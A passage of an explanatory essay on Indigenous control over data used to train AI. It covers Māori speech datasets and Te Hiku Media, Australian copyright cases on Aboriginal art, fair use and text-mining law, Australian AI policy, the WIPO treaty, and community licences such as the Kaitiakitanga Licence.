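The result was also poor Māori. Duncan and colleagues assessed it as they would a student's work and found wrong particles, misplaced long-vowel marks and sentences that followed English grammar. The translator used *taumaha*, a word for physical or emotional weight, to describe heavy traffic. Only four people read the text aloud, and two of them had poor pronunciation. The text mentions Māori people four times, always in connection with their arrival in New Zealand some 800 years ago.

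FLEURS scores, including Whisper's 38.5 percent, are therefore an unreliable measure of how well a model understands Māori. A model could lose marks for writing good Māori where the test sentence is bad. Developers who train on the data may also pass its mistakes on to a model that learners then trust. One advantage of an open licence over scraping is that people can inspect the data. Te Hiku's staff could list the faults in FLEURS, but not those in Whisper's training data.

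### Partnerships and paid licences

Partnerships and licences should protect Indigenous authority best, because a developer has to ask someone before it gets the data. But the protection depends on whom the developer asks. For example, a company could license recordings from the Lakota Language Consortium without Standing Rock's agreement.

Some peoples who hold their own recordings refuse to let companies use them. Peter-Lucas Jones, Te Hiku Media's chief executive, told Context that it had turned down several companies that wanted to commercialise its data. Michael Running Wolf, founder of the nonprofit Indigenous in AI, said many communities refuse to work with a handful of large corporations. He said federally recognised tribes in the United States can restrict data collection on their reservations, but companies can avoid a tribe's jurisdiction by collecting elsewhere, where they have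 no legal obligation to pay. He suggested an Indigenous data cooperative that would pay communities and speed up research.

Refusal is only useful if the company can't get similar data elsewhere, so each way of collecting material without consent makes refusal less effective. A people with unique recordings, such as interviews with the last generation of native speakers, has more bargaining power than one whose material is all online.

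When its licence runs out, a developer can delete the recordings, but the model's weights will still reflect them unless the contract requires the developer to withdraw or retrain the model. By contrast, a photographer whose ten-year approval at Uluṟu runs out can stop selling the picture. Even a clear licence may therefore not cover the model, which is what the company sells. Contracts could extend the licence to the model as well as the files, but the company may not want to pay the price.

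Te Hiku Media's work with NVIDIA, the chipmaker, is another kind of partnership. Te Hiku used NVIDIA's toolkit to train its own model on its own archive. The company supplies software and the people keep the recordings, which avoids many of the questions about consent. But this arrangement requires engineers, computers and money. New Zealand's government is funding Te Hiku's language project for seven years from 2020, and few small peoples have such support.

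### What newer models disclose

Whisper's developers at least published the number of hours of training audio for each language. The product pages of some current commercial systems instead describe accuracy or language coverage, which helps customers judge the product. ElevenLabs' *Free Maori Speech to Text Transcription* lists Māori among languages with word error rates between 10 and 25 percent. AssemblyAI advertises a 2026 model that covers Māori, among many other languages. A Māori speaker can't learn from this information whose recordings the systems were trained on.

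Small projects tend to disclose more. Telkom University's *Maori text to speech model spurns big techs values* (2026) describes a synthetic Māori voice that two researchers, Keegan and Eng, built from under eight hours of good recordings. A professional evaluator judged its naturalness and pronunciation, the researchers asked 68 fluent speakers to listen to it, and its word error rate was 6.78 percent. Azin and colleagues likewise name the programmes their 417 documents came from. Eight hours of speech or 417 documents are much easier to describe than a large part of the internet, so the difference partly reflects size, not only willingness to disclose.

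Developers also have reasons to disclose less. The complaint about Whisper began with a number that OpenAI had published voluntarily. A company that publishes nothing about its Māori data may get fewer complaints from Māori organisations, even if it used more of their material. Unless every developer has to disclose its data, the most open ones will attract the most criticism.

A developer could name its larger sources for each language, such as a broadcaster, an archive or a video channel, and say whether anyone gave permission. This would be useful even without a list of every file. Whisper's team had sorted its sources by size, so it could probably have done this quickly for Māori. That would have answered Mahelona's question without releasing any recordings.

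### The case for including small languages

Developers have a serious argument for training on public material. The people who published it online let anyone listen to it and learn from it, and a speech recogniser that learns how Māori sounds doesn't sell anyone's interview. If developers had to find and persuade an authority for each of thousands of languages, they would probably build tools only for the few that bring in the most money. OpenAI released Whisper for free, hoping it would let developers add voice interfaces to many more applications, and speakers of a language that Whisper can't handle get none of that benefit.

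Meta made the case for small languages more directly. In *Scaling Speech Technology to 1,000+ Languages* (2024; opening reproduced in Bartelds, *Improving Universal Access to Modern Speech Technology*), Vineel Pratap and colleagues point out that speech technology covers about a hundred of the world's more than 7,000 languages. Many of the others could disappear this century, and they suggest that this narrow coverage may contribute to the loss. They trained a speech recogniser for 1,107 languages, mainly on readings of publicly available religious texts.

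The error rates below, from the FLEURS test, show how leaving a language out of the training data can affect transcription accuracy. The hours are those of transcribed speech in Whisper's training data.

| Language | Hours in Whisper | Whisper's error rate | Meta's error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 438,218 | 4.2% | 12.3% |
| French | 9,752 | 8.3% | 15.0% |
| Welsh | 73 | 33.0% | 20.9% |
| Swahili | 5.4 | 39.3% | 16.0% |
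| Shona | none | 121.0% | 29.6% |

Radford and colleagues found that, across languages, Whisper's error rate halved for every sixteenfold increase in training data. Meta's model was trained on far less labelled speech but did better on the small languages, with an average error rate of 18.7 percent on 54 languages against Whisper's 44.3. Part of the gain came from a language model built from web text, without which Meta's average was 32.5 percent. Speakers of Shona or Swahili are better off with such a tool than with Whisper alone, so not every use of public material is a loss to the people it came from.

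The quantity argument is weaker than it looks, though. By Whisper's trend, going from 400 to 5,000 hours should cut an error rate by a factor of $12.5^{1/4}$, or about 1.9, which would have taken Te Hiku Media's model from 27 percent to about 14. It reached 10, but Te Hiku also changed the model's design, so careful data selection can't explain all of the improvement. Thousands of hours of mislabelled "Welsh" did little for Welsh translation. Keegan and Eng's eight hours were enough for a synthetic voice, although a recogniser has to handle many more speakers and accents.

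Others object to the inclusion argument because of who gains. The Māori technologist Amber Craig told Hill (2026), in *Māori tech expert pushes back against AI's grab for Indigenous knowledge*, that offshore companies will make money from Māori data and "then sell it back to our own people". She compared this to settlers surveying, mapping and taking Māori land. Whisper doesn't fit this description very well, because anyone, including Māori, can use it for free. But any company can also build a paid product on it without owing the speakers anything. Whoever controls that product also decides which dialect it understands and whether to keep supporting the language.

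Jones accepts much of the developers' premise, telling Context that generative AI can "absolutely assist" in reviving Indigenous languages. New Zealand's government wants a million basic speakers of Māori by 2040. But he disagrees with the developers about who should decide, saying, "Ultimately, it is up to Māori to decide whether Siri should speak Māori." A year later he told Scoop (2024) that the bigger problem with global companies' poor pronunciation was that no proficient Māori speakers helped make the tools. He runs an organisation with its own tools to promote, but the faults in FLEURS support his criticism.

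Asking people for consent might also slow the work down or fail. Speech researchers at the University of Auckland who work with Māori experts wrote in *Hey, Siri* (2022) that they did not yet know whether community involvement would work, though they thought it would avoid a colonisation of speech technology. For a language with fifty speakers and no broadcaster, the choice may be between a tool built without proper consent and no tool.

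That is a reason to make exceptions for such languages, but it doesn't justify scraping Māori. Scraping tends to produce a good speech recogniser only for languages with a lot of speech online, and those languages usually have broadcasters, teachers or a language body that a developer could ask. The religious readings Meta used are the best counterexample, since they gave fairly good results for languages with little else on the web. But somebody recorded and published each set of readings, so Meta had someone to approach, even if that was a church or mission that couldn't speak for the people.

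## What the law protects and what it leaves out

A developer who copies a people's songs without consent breaks the law only if the copying infringes someone's legal right. For material on the web, that right is usually copyright, the exclusive right to copy and publish a work for a limited time. Copyright could partly substitute for the gate at Uluṟu, because an owner can sue a company that never signed a contract or entered the owner's land. But it covers only a small part of what Indigenous peoples regard as theirs.

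### Why copyright fits collective culture badly

Indigenous elders might ask a court to stop a company from using a song their people have sung for two hundred years.

Australia and other countries with English-style law generally recognise no copyright in a song unless someone has put it into material form, such as a score or a tape. Terri Janke makes the same point about stories passed on by word of mouth in *Minding Culture* (2003), her case studies for the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), the UN agency for patents, copyright and similar rights.

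The court would then look for an author, because copyright normally belongs to the person whose skill and labour produced the work. Several people can share copyright only if they worked together and their contributions can't be separated. A song that each generation altered a little has no such author. The elders who taught it don't qualify either, because supplying an idea for someone else to carry out does not make a person a joint author. Many peoples attribute their oldest songs and designs to ancestral beings. *True Tracks*, a doctoral thesis (Janke 2019), includes spiritual beings among the creators whom copyright law does not recognise.

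Even if the elders could name a composer, the copyright would probably have expired, because in Australia and the European Union it normally ends 70 years after the author's death. The work then enters the public domain, and anyone may use it without asking, but the people's own duty to look after the song does not expire.

Copyright also protects only expression, meaning a song's particular words and melody, and not its style or the knowledge in it. If a verse says where to find water in a dry year, a company can publish that fact in its own words. The music industry researcher Morrow (2026), in *Australia's new copyright laws make AI companies pay for the creativity they train on*, argues that AI developers can exploit this gap because their models extract patterns from songs and books without copying any of them exactly. This is only partly right, because a developer has to copy the files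 to train on them, and that copying can infringe even if the model never repeats a line.

A recording of the song has its own copyright, which usually belongs to whoever made the recording. Since 2005, Australian law has also counted performers among the owners of recordings of their live performances. This could give a singer's family some say, though the rules for older recordings are much weaker.

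Moral rights, which Australia introduced in December 2000, let authors insist on credit and object to degrading treatment of their work, and authors normally keep them even after selling the copyright. But only individuals have these rights, as McIntyre and O'Dell point out in *Copyright and other protections*, so a clan can't object in its own name if someone distorts its design.

### Carpets from Vietnam

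Copyright protects new work by recent artists, even if they use very old designs. A group of Aboriginal artists won *Milpurrurru v Indofurn* on this basis in 1994. Indofurn, a Perth company, had imported carpets made in Vietnam that copied works by eight artists from Arnhem Land and Central Australia. It brought in 246 carpets between 1991 and 1994 and sold some for more than A$4,000 each. Staff at an Indigenous arts organisation found out when a salesperson from a Sydney shop asked them whether the "Aboriginal carpets" were authentic.

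One of the artists was Banduk Marika, whose print shows a waterhole associated with the creation ancestors of her clan, the Rirratjingu. The print had appeared in a portfolio that the national gallery produced to teach students about Indigenous culture, and the factory had a copy. According to Janke, the traditional custodians accept reproduction in prestigious publications that educate outsiders, but they did not accept a carpet that people would walk on. Much cultural material probably reaches training corpora in a similar way, after someone has published it for teaching.

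After production had begun, Indofurn wrote to the arts organisation offering payment and enclosed a cheque for A$750, about A$14 a carpet. The letter went to the wrong address. When the artists heard about the carpets months later, they refused permission.

The company at first disputed that art based on traditional designs was original enough for copyright, but conceded the point by the end of the trial. Justice John von Doussa held that the works showed great skill and originality. He also ruled against the company over carpets that simplified or altered the art, because the importance of the part copied mattered more than its size. In one case that part depicted a sacred men's story.

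The judge considered the clans' own law when he set the damages. Under that law, artists are responsible for any misuse of a clan design, even if they knew nothing about it. Marika hid the carpets from her clan while she started the lawsuit because she feared that her family might stop her from making art or limit her part in ceremonies. The award took this kind of harm into account. The judge also gave the artists a single collective sum so they could divide it according to their customs, and they later agreed to equal shares regardless of how many carpets had copied each work. He did not give the clans any right of their own.

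The award came to about A$188,640. Roughly A$90,000 was for the value of the infringing carpets and A$12,000 for the reduced value of the copyrights, and the rest included sums for deliberate infringement and cultural harm. The artists never received the full amount. An appeal court relieved two directors of liability for A$43,222 of it, the company was wound up, and its active director went bankrupt. The arts organisation later found another Indofurn carpet that was very similar to Marika's print, with a dragon in place of her goannas. Public arts and Indigenous bodies had paid for the lawsuit, which few clans could have afforded alone.

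### The waterhole painting and the clan's claim

In *Bulun Bulun v R & T Textiles* (1998), the same judge considered whether a clan has a right of its own. In 1978, John Bulun Bulun, a senior man of the Ganalbingu people of Arnhem Land, had painted magpie geese and water lilies at a waterhole. R & T Textiles imported about 7,600 metres of fabric that copied much of the painting, and shops had sold about 4,231 metres by the time he sued. The company immediately admitted infringement, withdrew the fabric and later accepted permanent court orders against copying the work again.

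That settled the artist's case, but George Milpurrurru, the most senior Ganalbingu man, asked the court to recognise that his people also had an ownership interest in the copyright. Bulun Bulun testified that the creator ancestor gave his forebears the land, the ceremonies and the paintings together, and that the painting was "like the title of our people" to the land. He could probably have allowed an art book to print the painting without consulting anyone, but all the traditional owners had to agree to mass production on fabric. Training a commercial model looks more like mass production than printing in an art book, although Ganalbingu law might well treat it as something new.

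The Federal Court of Australia rejected Milpurrurru's ownership claim because copyright in Australia exists only under the Copyright Act, which makes the author the owner and allows group ownership only through joint authorship. Bulun Bulun alone had painted the work. The court also found that he had not set up a trust for his people, since he sold the painting and kept the money, apparently without breaking Ganalbingu law.

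The judge thought there might have been more room for collective ownership in 1788, when Britain claimed Australia. At that time, English judge-made law gave authors a perpetual right in unpublished works, and Aboriginal laws about art had survived the arrival of English law. But a British act of 1911, which Australia adopted the following year, replaced the judge-made right with statutory copyright.

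Milpurrurru's lawyers had also suggested that rights in the painting came with title to the land. They did not press this argument, so the court did not decide it, but the judge warned that it might conflict with a basic principle of Australian law, that ownership of land and ownership of art are separate. The Ganalbingu regard land and art as one inheritance, but a court would treat them as different kinds of property, so authority over land does not carry over to images.

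The clan's senior people had allowed Bulun Bulun to use its ritual knowledge only because they trusted him, and the court held that this made him a fiduciary, someone legally obliged to protect the clan's interests. He could sell his work, but he could not exploit it in ways contrary to Ganalbingu law, and he had to take reasonable steps against anyone who infringed the copyright. Because he had already taken such steps, the court dismissed Milpurrurru's claim.

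The judge added that if an artist failed to act, the clan could go to court itself. In an extreme case, such as when an artist denied having any duty, the court could treat him as holding the copyright on trust for the clan. This goes further than the carpets case, where clan law only helped to measure the artists' loss. But the judge did not need these remarks to decide the case, and nobody argued the textile company's side, so a later court could be more cautious.

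The clan's claim also depends on an existing copyright. If the painting had been 300 years old, there would have been no copyright for Bulun Bulun to protect on the clan's behalf.

*Bulun Bulun* would be most useful where an identifiable artist painted a clan design with permission and an AI developer then copied the painting without a licence. If the artist did not sue, the clan might be able to. If the artist had sold the developer a valid licence, the clan's main remedy would be against the artist, which would do little to get the painting removed from the training data.

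In an earlier case, *Yumbulul v Reserve Bank of Australia* (1991), an artist licensed more than he intended. He had made a sacred morning star pole, used in funeral rites, with his clan's authority. He licensed the reproduction rights to an agency, which let the bank print the pole on a ten-dollar note. McIntyre and O'Dell report that his community severely criticised him. The court accepted that he had mistakenly thought the licence would limit use of the pole much as customary law did. It also acknowledged that copyright law gave communities inadequate control over works that were communal in origin, but this did not help him.

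### Secrets that someone promised to keep

A claim for breach of confidence does not require an author or a fixed work. In 1940 Pitjantjatjara elders showed the anthropologist Charles Mountford sacred places and objects in confidence. More than thirty years later he published photographs and drawings of them in *Nomads of the Australian Desert*. Members of the Pitjantjatjara Council argued that letting women, children and uninitiated men see this material could seriously disrupt their society, and in *Foster v Mountford* (1976) a court granted an injunction against the book.

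Breach of confidence seems to be the most promising existing rule for restricted recordings. Someone who taped a secret song, however old, on the understanding that only certain people would hear it may have a duty of confidence, and courts can extend that duty to a company that knows about it.

However, the rule applies only if someone shared the material in confidence and the community acts before it becomes widely known. An everyday lullaby was never secret, and a sacred song that an archive put online fifteen years ago may have lost its protection. The Pitjantjatjara could also identify the book and sue a publisher in Australia, whereas most large training corpora are private.

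### When developers may copy without permission

Where copyright does exist, countries disagree about whether a developer needs the owner's permission to train on the work.

American copyright law has a flexible defence called fair use. Courts consider the purpose of the copying, the kind of work, how much of it the user took, and the effect on the work's market. In June 2025 two federal judges in California applied the defence to AI training. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup held that training on books was fair use, but that building a permanent library of pirated copies was not. Two days later, in *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta because the authors had offered too little evidence of market harm, although he thought such copying would often be illegal.

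Later developments have not settled the issue. Anthropic agreed to pay US$1.5 billion over the pirated books but did not have to delete or change its models, according to *On our terms* (2026) by the law firm MinterEllisonRuddWatts. In September 2026 a federal appeals court rejected the fair use defence of ROSS Intelligence, which had trained a legal search tool on a competitor's case summaries. According to *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (The Rio Times, 2026), the court distinguished that tool from generative AI.

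Fair use seems a particularly poor fit for cultural material because it gives so much weight to market harm. A novelist can argue that a model floods the market with similar novels, but Banduk Marika's main complaint was that the carpets desecrated her clan's story and put her standing at risk. A people that would never license a ceremonial song may find it hard to show lost sales, even though refusing to sell is how it exercises its authority.

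The European Union's 2019 copyright directive has two exceptions for text and data mining, which let people copy works for computer analysis without permission. Under the general exception, anyone with lawful access to a work may copy it unless the rightsholder has opted out, which for online material normally means a machine-readable notice. Under the research exception, research organisations and heritage institutions may copy works for scientific research, and rightsholders can't opt out. In September 2024 a Hamburg court let LAION rely on the research exception after a photographer sued over a picture that LAION had copied to build its dataset.

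The EU's AI Act also requires developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for respecting opt-outs and to publish a summary of their training data. For scraped material, the summary generally has to name only the top 10 percent of web domains by amount of content. Morrow calls this scope narrow. A community radio station's website would probably not be on the list, so its staff could not tell whether a developer had respected their opt-out.

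The opt-out is also available only to the rightsholder. A university that owns a recording can opt out, but the people whose song is on the recording cannot. If no rightsholder exists, nobody can opt out.

Singapore expressly exempts copying for computer analysis, including commercial training. Britain and New Zealand are still deciding. Britain's government first backed an exception with an opt-out, but it no longer has a preferred option after creative industries campaigned against the proposal. New Zealand's cabinet has asked for a report on copyright and generative AI by 31 March 2027.

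### Australia says no to an exception

Australia's position is close to what advocates of consent want, at least for copyright owners. In October 2025 the government ruled out a text and data mining exception. On 15 July 2026 Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced a mandatory national framework for AI and a new Office of AI. According to Hamilton Locke's *No free pass for AI*, he said that no company should train on Australian books, music, art or news without "the artist's control", including control of the price, and that "anything less, is theft". The government expects to introduce legislation in early 2027.

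Copyright law is under considerable commercial pressure. MinterEllisonRuddWatts reports that Anthropic was considering a US$15 billion data centre investment and that copyright law had held it back. According to Hamilton Locke, Anthropic complained that it could not efficiently find and license work from the many smaller rightsholders. Anthropic has not asked for an exemption, but a separate industry proposal reportedly offered A$350 million a year for artists and more than A$50 billion in data centres in return for special exemptions. Independent senator David Pocock called that proposal the "ultimate dirty deal".

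It is less clear whether the promised control will include a right to refuse. The attorney-general is consulting on three models: statutory licensing, collective licensing and voluntary agreements. Under a statutory licence, anyone can use a work if they pay a set fee, and the owner can't refuse. Under collective licensing, a society grants permission for many owners at once. The Digital Creators Coalition (2026), an industry lobby group, wrote to Albanese on 2 November that the government seemed to be abandoning its promise by considering statutory licences, extended collective licences and licensing quotas. An extended collective licence also covers owners who never joined the society, though they can usually opt out.

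On 24 November a parliamentary committee recommended making it "easier and fairer" for creators to get paid by companies that train large language models in Australia, with strong penalties. The music rights society APRA AMCOS, in *The certainty AI companies want is called a licence*, welcomed the committee's finding that creators must keep control of their work. In *AI is learning from creators' work*, the lawyer Karnika Bansal (2026) comments on both the report and a possible class action that Shine Lawyers had begun to investigate four days earlier. She sees a conflict between them, because a payment scheme assumes that training may go ahead if developers pay, while a lawsuit over unlicensed training would claim that it needed consent.

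The difference matters more to Indigenous artists than to most others. Under *Bulun Bulun*, an artist who uses a clan's ritual knowledge must try to prevent misuse of the work. Under a statutory licence with no exceptions, the artist would receive a fee but have no legal means of carrying out that duty. If Australia chooses statutory licensing, the obvious fix would be to exempt works that contain clan knowledge.

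New rules will also be hard to apply to models trained abroad or before the law changes. The committee's recommendation on payment refers to training in Australia, and a developer could train elsewhere. Indofurn lost even though the carpets came from Vietnam, because Australian law prohibits importing an article for sale if the importer should have known that making it in Australia would infringe copyright. It is doubtful that a model trained overseas counts as such an article. In November 2025 an English judge held in Getty Images' case against the developer Stability AI that model weights were not an "infringing copy" because they did not store the pictures. The same month a Munich court decided that OpenAI's models did contain copies of song lyrics they had memorised. Australian courts don't have to follow either ruling.

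The larger problem is that most traditional culture has no copyright for an exception to affect. Australia's decision to reject a copyright exception for AI training protects a contemporary Aboriginal painter's work from being used without permission, but an ancient song remains as free to copy as before. Morrow welcomes the government's decision but argues that the most important detail for First Nations peoples is whether the framework treats their knowledge as a category of its own.

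### A promised law and an international treaty

According to the Queensland Law Handbook (2026), updated in February, the Australian government has committed to work with First Nations peoples on a stand-alone law for traditional knowledge and cultural expressions. The law would also deal with fake art and souvenirs. In November, the Lowy Institute's *First Nations IP protection risks going from "miracle to mirage"* still described this as work in progress. Until there is a bill, nobody can tell whether the law would apply to AI training.

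Earlier promises are a reason for caution. In 1994 a government discussion paper proposed special legislation for Indigenous art, but it led to no findings or recommendations. In May 2003 the government announced plans for communal moral rights, which would have depended on an agreement between an artist and a community, and hoped to introduce them by the end of that year. McIntyre and O'Dell wrote in September 2005 that these rights had still not been introduced, and the Copyright Act still does not include them.

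The WIPO Treaty on Intellectual Property, Genetic Resources and Associated Traditional Knowledge, which member states adopted in May 2024, covers only patents. An applicant whose invention is based on a genetic resource, such as a medicinal plant, must disclose the resource's country of origin. If the invention is based on traditional knowledge about the resource, the applicant must name the people or community that provided the knowledge. The treaty doesn't require the applicant to obtain consent or pay anyone, and a patent office normally can't cancel a patent just because the applicant failed to disclose this information.

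These rules will rarely cover a song or a language recording. The treaty might matter for AI if a company used a model trained on accounts of traditional remedies to find a new drug. The company might then have to name the people the knowledge came from, but it may well not know which accounts had influenced the model's suggestion.

The treaty takes effect only after 15 ratifications. By mid-November 2026 it had four, from Malawi, Uganda, Peru and Albania, and Australia was still moving towards ratification. According to the Lowy Institute article, if the big manufacturing economies don't join, the paperwork will fall mainly on small Australian firms and the treaty will do little to constrain foreign ones.

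WIPO's member states are negotiating protection for songs, designs and stories separately, under the term "traditional cultural expressions". The committee responsible dates from 2000 and also did the preparatory work for the patent treaty. It has draft provisions on cultural expressions, but member states have not agreed on a treaty. They disagree about, among other things, who would hold the right, how long it would last and which uses would be free, which are also the points on which copyright fits collective culture badly.

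### One song in three places

Suppose an elder sang a traditional song in 1975 for a linguist employed by a university. Nobody knows who composed the song. The university owns the recording and put it on a public website in 2010. A developer copies it from there to train a speech model. Who could stop this use varies little from place to place.

| Where the copying happens | Who controls the song itself? | Who could stop use of the 1975 recording? | What could the people do? |
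|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Nobody | The university, if a court rejects fair use | Ask the university to act |
| European Union | Nobody | The university, if it opted out in time, but not against scientific research | Ask the university to opt out |
| Australia | Nobody | The university, since there is no training exception | Ask the university to refuse a licence |

The university is better off in Australia than in the United States, but the people are in almost the same position in all three places because they depend on the university to act. If it licenses the recording to the developer, Australia's tougher rules don't help them. They might argue that the university owes them a duty like Bulun Bulun's, particularly if the linguist had promised to respect their customs. That would extend the 1998 ruling considerably, since Bulun Bulun's duty came from his place within Ganalbingu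 law.

If the song were restricted and the university had kept the tape in a closed file, the people could try to block its release as a breach of confidence. If the people's own organisation had made the recording, it would own the copyright and could refuse a licence in Australia or opt out in the EU. But it still couldn't stop someone else from learning the song, singing it in a studio and giving that version to a developer.

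### Excluding people without land

Legal power to exclude therefore exists without land, but it mostly protects a particular painting, recording or secret, not the culture it comes from. It also usually belongs to a person or institution that may or may not act for the people.

Indigenous peoples can make more use of copyright than they do now. A new painting of an old design gets its own copyright, and so does a new recording of an old song. The artist or performer can assign that copyright to an organisation the people control, which gives the people collective ownership by contract even though the Copyright Act doesn't provide it. This works best for material that isn't online yet, and old recordings still belong to others.

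Only a new kind of statute could protect the song itself. A model law that Pacific governments drafted in 2002 would require outsiders to get the traditional owners' prior and informed consent before reproducing traditional knowledge or cultural expressions, making them available online, or using them "in any other form". That wording seems broad enough to cover training. The Cook Islands passed a Traditional Knowledge Act in 2013, but a national law of this kind is difficult to enforce against a company that copies and trains in another country, which is why the stalled WIPO talks matter.

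Australia requires a permit to sell pictures of Uluṟu. The rule has no end date and the rock has no author, which weakens the objection that a right lacking both is foreign to Western law. Legislators could write a similar rule for songs, but they would first have to decide who may give permission when several communities sing the same one.

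## Community licences, labels and withdrawal of consent

A people that records its own speakers and keeps the files can refuse a developer access without relying on copyright law. Te Hiku Media, the Māori broadcaster that refused to build on Whisper, goes further than most by keeping its recordings on its own platform and requiring anyone who wants to build on its models to sign an agreement first. Other communities put their data online with conditions attached, and so rely more on the honesty of the people who download it.

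### Ten days of reading aloud

In 2013 Te Hiku Media met its community's elders to decide how to share its archive online. According to NVIDIA, the elders wanted people to hear the stories rather than have them sit on cassettes in boxes. The archive now includes about 1,000 hours of recordings of native speakers, some of them born in the late nineteenth century. Transcribing it all by hand would have taken far more staff time than Te Hiku had, so in 2016 it started work on speech recognition.

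A speech recogniser learns from labelled speech, meaning recordings paired with the exact words. Te Hiku explained the project to elders and asked them to come to the station and read phrases aloud. Their voices were the closest match to the archive, but they could not supply enough speech alone, so Te Hiku opened the work to the public with its Kōrero Māori campaign. In ten days, more than 2,500 people signed up to read over 200,000 phrases, producing more than 300 hours of labelled speech.

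The readers gave their recordings under the Kaitiakitanga Licence, which commits Te Hiku to using the data only for the benefit of the Māori people. Kaitiakitanga is a Māori concept of guardianship, in which a holder cares for something on behalf of others. The promise probably helped to recruit readers, but a radio station asking its own listeners had other advantages too, and there was no similar campaign without the licence for comparison.

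### What the Kaitiakitanga Licence allows

Te Hiku has written a version of the licence for each of its products. Rongo is a pronunciation app, and Kaituhi is a transcription service. Papa Reo is an interface that lets other people's software send speech to Te Hiku's models and get results back.

Te Hiku Media's *Papa Reo API Kaitiakitanga License* allows people access as long as their intentions fit Māori customs, protocols and values. Unlike an open licence, it lets Te Hiku decide who gets access.

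*How Indigenous communities in New Zealand are protecting their data* (Kukutai, 2024) lists the forbidden uses as surveillance, tracking, building Māori corpora, mining Māori data and anything else inconsistent with Māori data sovereignty principles. Te Hiku Media's *Kaituhi Kaitiakitanga License* also forbids using the transcription service to build Māori datasets or language models. Without that rule, a company could feed years of Māori radio into the service and train a rival model on the transcripts without using Te Hiku's own recordings.

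Guardians, or *kaitiaki*, hold the power to decide. Te Hiku Media remains guardian of the tools. Anyone who uploads a recording to Kaituhi stays guardian of it and decides who else in their group can use it, following the customs attached to it. Rongo scores a learner's pronunciation on the phone and sends nothing away unless the learner chooses to share. If they do, Te Hiku becomes guardian of the recording and its scores. It may use them to improve its models and for Māori-led research on pronunciation, as long as the purpose fits the revival of the language.

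Kaituhi's licence has no procedure for checking that an uploader is entitled to act as guardian, so someone who uploads a tape of another family's elder gets the control that the family should have. Rongo's licence has no clause on withdrawing a recording after sharing it. Te Hiku describes the licence as a living document that it will change as it sees fit. Unlike a photographer at Uluṟu, an applicant Te Hiku turns down has no tribunal to go to.

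The licence is enforceable mainly because users sign a contract. According to Kukutai, everyone who wants to use the Papa Reo interface must sign a legally binding agreement not to use it for the prohibited purposes. If a user breaks the agreement, Te Hiku can sue for breach of contract or, presumably, cut off access. The interface also limits what users can take away, because software that sends in speech gets back text or a score, not the recordings used to train the model. Rongo is a partial exception, since its model runs on the learner's phone.

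The New Zealand Electronic Text Centre distributes the Legal Māori Corpus, and anyone who presses the download button agrees to use it only for genuine research. A program that fetched the file directly would skip this step.

A contract binds only those who agree to it. If someone recorded stories from Te Hiku's listening app and a developer obtained the copy, the developer would have no contract with Te Hiku, which would then have to rely on copyright. No case under the licence seems to have reached a court, so it is hard to know how a judge would interpret a ban on uses "inconsistent with" a set of principles.

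The licence has spread a little beyond Te Hiku. According to Digital.govt.nz's *Sharing cultural content made with the Lab*, a New Zealand government lab uses it by default, with Te Hiku's permission, for content that contains Māori knowledge. Other organisations also need permission because Te Hiku holds the copyright in the licence text. Te Hiku Media staff say in *Data Sovereignty and the Kaitiakitanga License* (2022) that they are a small team and give priority to Indigenous communities and those who support them.

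### African licences with different terms for outsiders

Two African licences let anyone download the data but require more of wealthier users. The legal scholars Chijioke Okorie and Melissa Omino designed the Nwulite Obodo Open Data Licence after consulting African language communities. Tarkowski (2026) explains in *NOODL* that every user must credit the source and release any adapted version under the same licence. Users in countries that the World Bank classes as high-income must also give something back before they use the data. The data provider chooses what they give, which can be money, computing power, training or a share in the project.

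The licence allows commercial use, so the extra duty depends only on where the user is. The World Bank doesn't class China as a high-income country, so a Chinese AI company has the same duties as a student in Nairobi. Tarkowski considers this a flaw, since Chinese and American companies both dominate the field.

The Esethu licence, which the South African laboratory Lelapa AI developed with the transcription company Way With Words, favours African users. *The Esethu Framework* (Rajab, Aremu and colleagues, 2025) describes a free licence for research and non-commercial use, and a commercial licence that only non-African buyers pay for. A company counts as African if its registration and headquarters are in an African country, or if Africans hold the largest share in it. An American company with a Nairobi office would therefore pay for commercial use. *The Nwulite Obodo Open Data License*,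 from CIPIT, a law centre in Kenya, defines the favoured user as a citizen and resident of a developing country, which fits individuals better than companies.

Both licences are much weaker than Te Hiku's on who decides. The first data under Esethu is ten hours of isiXhosa read aloud by eight people, and the language has about eight million native speakers. Companies apply to the dataset's commercial partner, not to a body that represents isiXhosa speakers. The first Nwulite Obodo dataset, of speech in Dholuo, did better because the people who helped to make it chose the licence in workshops. But only these contributors chose it, and about five million people in Kenya speak Dholuo.

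Both build on the licences of Creative Commons, a nonprofit that writes standard copyright permissions, so they have the same limitation. These licences permit uses that would otherwise infringe copyright, and Creative Commons accepts that its terms don't apply where the law already allows the use. A research institute in the EU that mines the isiXhosa recordings for science, or an American company that wins a fair use argument, could therefore ignore the conditions.

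Tarkowski leaves open what a community could do if a company took the data and gave nothing back. Someone would first have to notice by monitoring what users do after they download the data, and few language projects have the staff for that. There are no known cases of either licence being enforced, but neither has been used much yet. Tarkowski counts one dataset under the Nwulite Obodo licence, and *Mafoko* (2025), a collection of terms in South African languages, also uses it.

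### Labels and notices

A Traditional Knowledge Label is a tag that a community writes and attaches to a digital record to explain how others should use it. The organisation Local Contexts runs the system. Passamaquoddy labels now accompany the 1890 wax cylinder recordings in the Library of Congress. A related set of ten Biocultural Labels covers research data on plants, animals and genes. One is for material in which several communities have rights, and another is for communities that are open to commercial use. Three Māori tribes have applied these labels to a national database of plants, fungi and microbes.

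Labels are not legally enforceable, as Kukutai points out, and they mainly help institutions and researchers "wanting to do the right thing". A company that scrapes the material may never notice a label or may ignore it, and the community cannot sue over the label alone. The label could still be useful as evidence in a claim for breach of confidence, which can depend on what the company knew. A company that copied labelled material would find it harder to argue that it didn't know the material was restricted.

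The New Zealand government lab writes its licence terms into the image, report or video itself so that nobody loses them by accident. The terms then stay with a picture when a program collects it without the page it appears on, but they are still lost when a model is trained on the picture.

Machine-readable opt-outs are written for crawlers, the programs that collect web pages. The usual form is robots.txt, a small text file that lists the parts of a website crawlers should leave alone. The file doesn't block crawlers, and their owners choose whether to obey it, although in the EU a proper notice also has legal force against text and data mining that isn't for scientific research. Only whoever runs the website can add the file.

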